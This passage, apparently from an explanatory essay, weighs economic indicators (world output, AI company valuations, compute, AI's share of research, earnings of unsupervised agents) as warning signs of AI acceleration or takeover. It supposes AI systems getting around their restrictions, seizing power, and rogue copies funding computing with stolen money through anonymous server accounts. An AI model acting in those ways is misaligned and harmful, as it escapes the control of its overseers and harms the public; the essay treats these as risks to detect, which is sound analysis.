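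*q* might well be negative, because AI systems learn most easily from tasks with quick, clear results. A programmer can quickly test whether a program runs faster, but an insurer may not learn for months whether it settled a claim correctly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect any near-term acceleration to be mostly in software, mathematics, games and similar fields. They acknowledge that the clean split is a strong simplification, since better coding has some economic value of its own.

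Narrow progress could also suddenly become broad. An AI system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover one that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use. There would have been almost no sign in economic output that this jump in capabilities was coming.

Narrow capabilities alone would give an AI system only some kinds of leverage. The break-ins of 2026 required skill with software, which a narrow acceleration would improve. A political takeover would also require judgement about people, which is harder to test than software skill and may improve no faster than the ability to run a shop.

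### Why lasting power might leave traces

Chips wear out, and replacing them takes factories, electricity, transport and suppliers in many countries. If an AI system seized power by force before machines could do this work, it could easily disrupt the trade that its own computers depended on. For machines to do the work, someone would first have to build them, and factories and power stations worth even 1 percent of world output, or about $1 trillion, would be very hard to hide.

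This is a good argument against a sudden violent takeover by AI systems that still need human workers. It is less convincing if people keep working, either because they haven't noticed the change or because they believe they are serving their own government. In Kokotajlo's expensive-AI scenario, the system needs more computing power and has to get around its restrictions, so the economic effects appear only after the point of no return.

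Investors might react sooner, because they would pay a lot for an early share of such a valuable technology. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a much better guide than world output. Investors already cover most of the leading developers' costs, although most firms still report no effect from AI.

But investors can also be late to recognize that powerful AI is coming. *AGI and the EMH*, a forum post from January 2023, claimed that markets were not expecting advanced AI within 30 years. Share prices also reflect the profits that owners expect to keep, so a company's share price could rise because its models are useful and well controlled, and might not rise if its system was about to make ownership worthless.

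### What other indicators would show

| Indicator | What a rise would reveal | When it would rise | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | AI does a large share of ordinary work | After wide adoption | Power that rests on a few systems |
| Value of AI companies | Investors expect large profits | Possibly years before output | Who controls the systems |
| Computing capacity | Developers can train and run more AI | Before the models that will use it | Better software on the same chips |
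| Share of AI research done by AI | Developers are handing over research | Before the resulting models reach customers | Work that developers don't report |
| Earnings of unsupervised agents | Agents are closer to paying for themselves | As soon as they find income | Hidden money, and power that needs no money |

Computing capacity is probably the easiest of these to check from outside, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Effective compute would be more informative, but outsiders can estimate its software part only after new models appear. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8 percent.

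The share of research done by AI would be the earliest sign of a narrow acceleration, but it can be misleading because AI can do a larger share of the work without speeding it up much. If AI instantly did 26 percent of a research project and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go only about 35 percent faster.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore want developers to publish more, including the share of technical advances that AI produces and how they split research spending among people, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would show whether more AI researchers would speed up progress or mostly wait for chips.

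Another useful measure is how well AI systems choose what to research. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models released in 2025. A developer could track this measure before letting a model make such decisions on its own.

The earnings of unsupervised agents would be the most direct evidence of whether AI systems could fund themselves, but there seem to be no published figures for them. World output couldn't be used instead, because even 10,000 rogue copies would need only about 0.0003 percent of it to pay for their computing. If they stole the money, statisticians wouldn't count it as output. Banks and companies that rent out chips would be more likely to notice, for instance if many accounts with no identifiable person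 behind them were paying for servers.
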